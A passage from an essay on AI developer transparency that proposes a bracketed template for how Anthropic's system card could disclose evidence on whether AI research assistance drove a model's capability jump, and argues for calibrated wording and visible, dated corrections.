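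The reviewer who judges the cuts should preferably not depend on the company's goodwill for future work. White's letter mentions Anthropic's work with the British government's AI Security Institute. A public body like that might read the uncut report on Parliament's behalf, which would also address any worry that a committee of politicians would leak it.

### The April passage, rewritten

Anthropic's original passage about the advance has four sentences. The version below gives much more detail about the evidence without describing the method. Letters and bracketed words stand for facts that Anthropic has not published. The 5.8-point figure comes from the later card for Opus 4.7.

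> Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend of our earlier models, or about five months of progress at the old rate, though the score has wide error bars. Our training compute grew [faster / no faster] than it usually does between models. In trials on smaller models, our old methods needed [A] to [B] times as much compute as our new ones for the same result. We estimate that the new methods account for [C]% to [D]% of the jump, and that [a larger training run accounts for / we cannot explain] the rest. One research advance accounts for most of the improvement in methods. We are not disclosing what kind of advance it is or its details, because they could help other developers make the same improvement. Our researchers first wrote down the main idea [before / after] they began to use [Claude model]. The best model available to them at the time was [Claude model]. We interviewed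 [E] of the [F] people who worked on the advance. [G] of them recalled a model suggesting the idea or helping to choose it, and [H] had used models to write code or run trials. For [I] of the [F] people, we compared their answers with dated notes, code history and conversations with Claude, and found [J] conflicts. [Reviewer] read a full description of the advance and [all / a sample / none] of these records. We asked [reviewer] whether people had made the advance without significant help from AI, and [reviewer] [agreed / disagreed / could not tell]. We had the right to cut [reviewer]'s statement, and we cut [nothing / the following, for this reason]. We think it [likely / more likely than not] that AI did not cause most of the jump. We will review this passage by [date], or sooner if new evidence changes our view.

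The new passage is a few hundred words long, in a card of more than 240 pages. Anthropic would probably object most to the sentence about compute. But that sentence gives no amount, and the company later let METR publish a similar finding, that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If the range from [A] to [B] reveals too much, Anthropic could show it to the reviewer and publish only whether the advance explains more than half of the jump.

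The passage also omits an exact date, which a rival might match to a conference or a new employee. To judge whether Claude could have supplied the idea, outsiders only need to know which Claude models existed when someone first wrote it down.

The form is useful whatever the answers are. If Anthropic interviewed all 12 people involved, compared every answer with the records, found no conflicts and got a reviewer's agreement, readers would have good reason to accept that people made the advance. If it interviewed only three of the 12, checked no records and showed the reviewer only a description of the method, it would struggle to justify the word "likely". The original passage would be equally true in both cases, but readers could tell them apart from the new one.

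### Wording and corrections

Anthropic stated its April conclusion with varying confidence, though the evidence was the same each time. In the summary of its release decision, it said it had "determined" that the gains came from factors other than AI-accelerated research. Later in the card it said it "believes" this, and in the passage about the advance it said it was confident. The summary paragraph, which many more people will read, omits the fact that the most direct evidence is private.

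A developer should express no more public confidence than the evidence it can share would support. If it knows more than it can show, pretending to be unsure would mislead people, but it can state both its confidence and the limits of its public evidence: "We are confident, but the evidence we can publish would not convince a sceptic." Anthropic came close to this when it called the interviews the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". METR separated the two in its May review, when it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate. The headline claim should reflect only the evidence the developer can publish, because people will repeat it without the explanation.

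Qualifications are quickly lost when others summarise a finding. METR limited its finding of a doubled pace to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) left out that limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Developers should state important limits in the same sentence as the claim.

A developer also has to correct its claims when they are no longer accurate, and Anthropic already has a way to do this, a change log at the front of the April card. The day after publishing the card, Anthropic fixed two misspelt model names, removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model and corrected its account of an outside group's findings, and it listed each change in the log. The log has no later entries, although Anthropic's view of the jump and of AI's part in its research changed a good deal over the following months. Readers have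 to find those changes in later cards and reports.

Corrections should leave the original text visible, so people can see what the developer believed at the time. METR did this with its May review. It published the original beside the updated version and advised readers to use the original. It also promised another update if Anthropic made changes that materially affected METR's opinions.

The explanation in the April card may still be true, in which case Anthropic has nothing to retract. But someone who reads only that card will learn that people were responsible for Anthropic's gains, without learning that by October METR attributed most of the company's acceleration to AI. Anthropic could add a dated note beside the passage, stating that the explanation applies only to the advance behind Mythos Preview and linking to the later findings.
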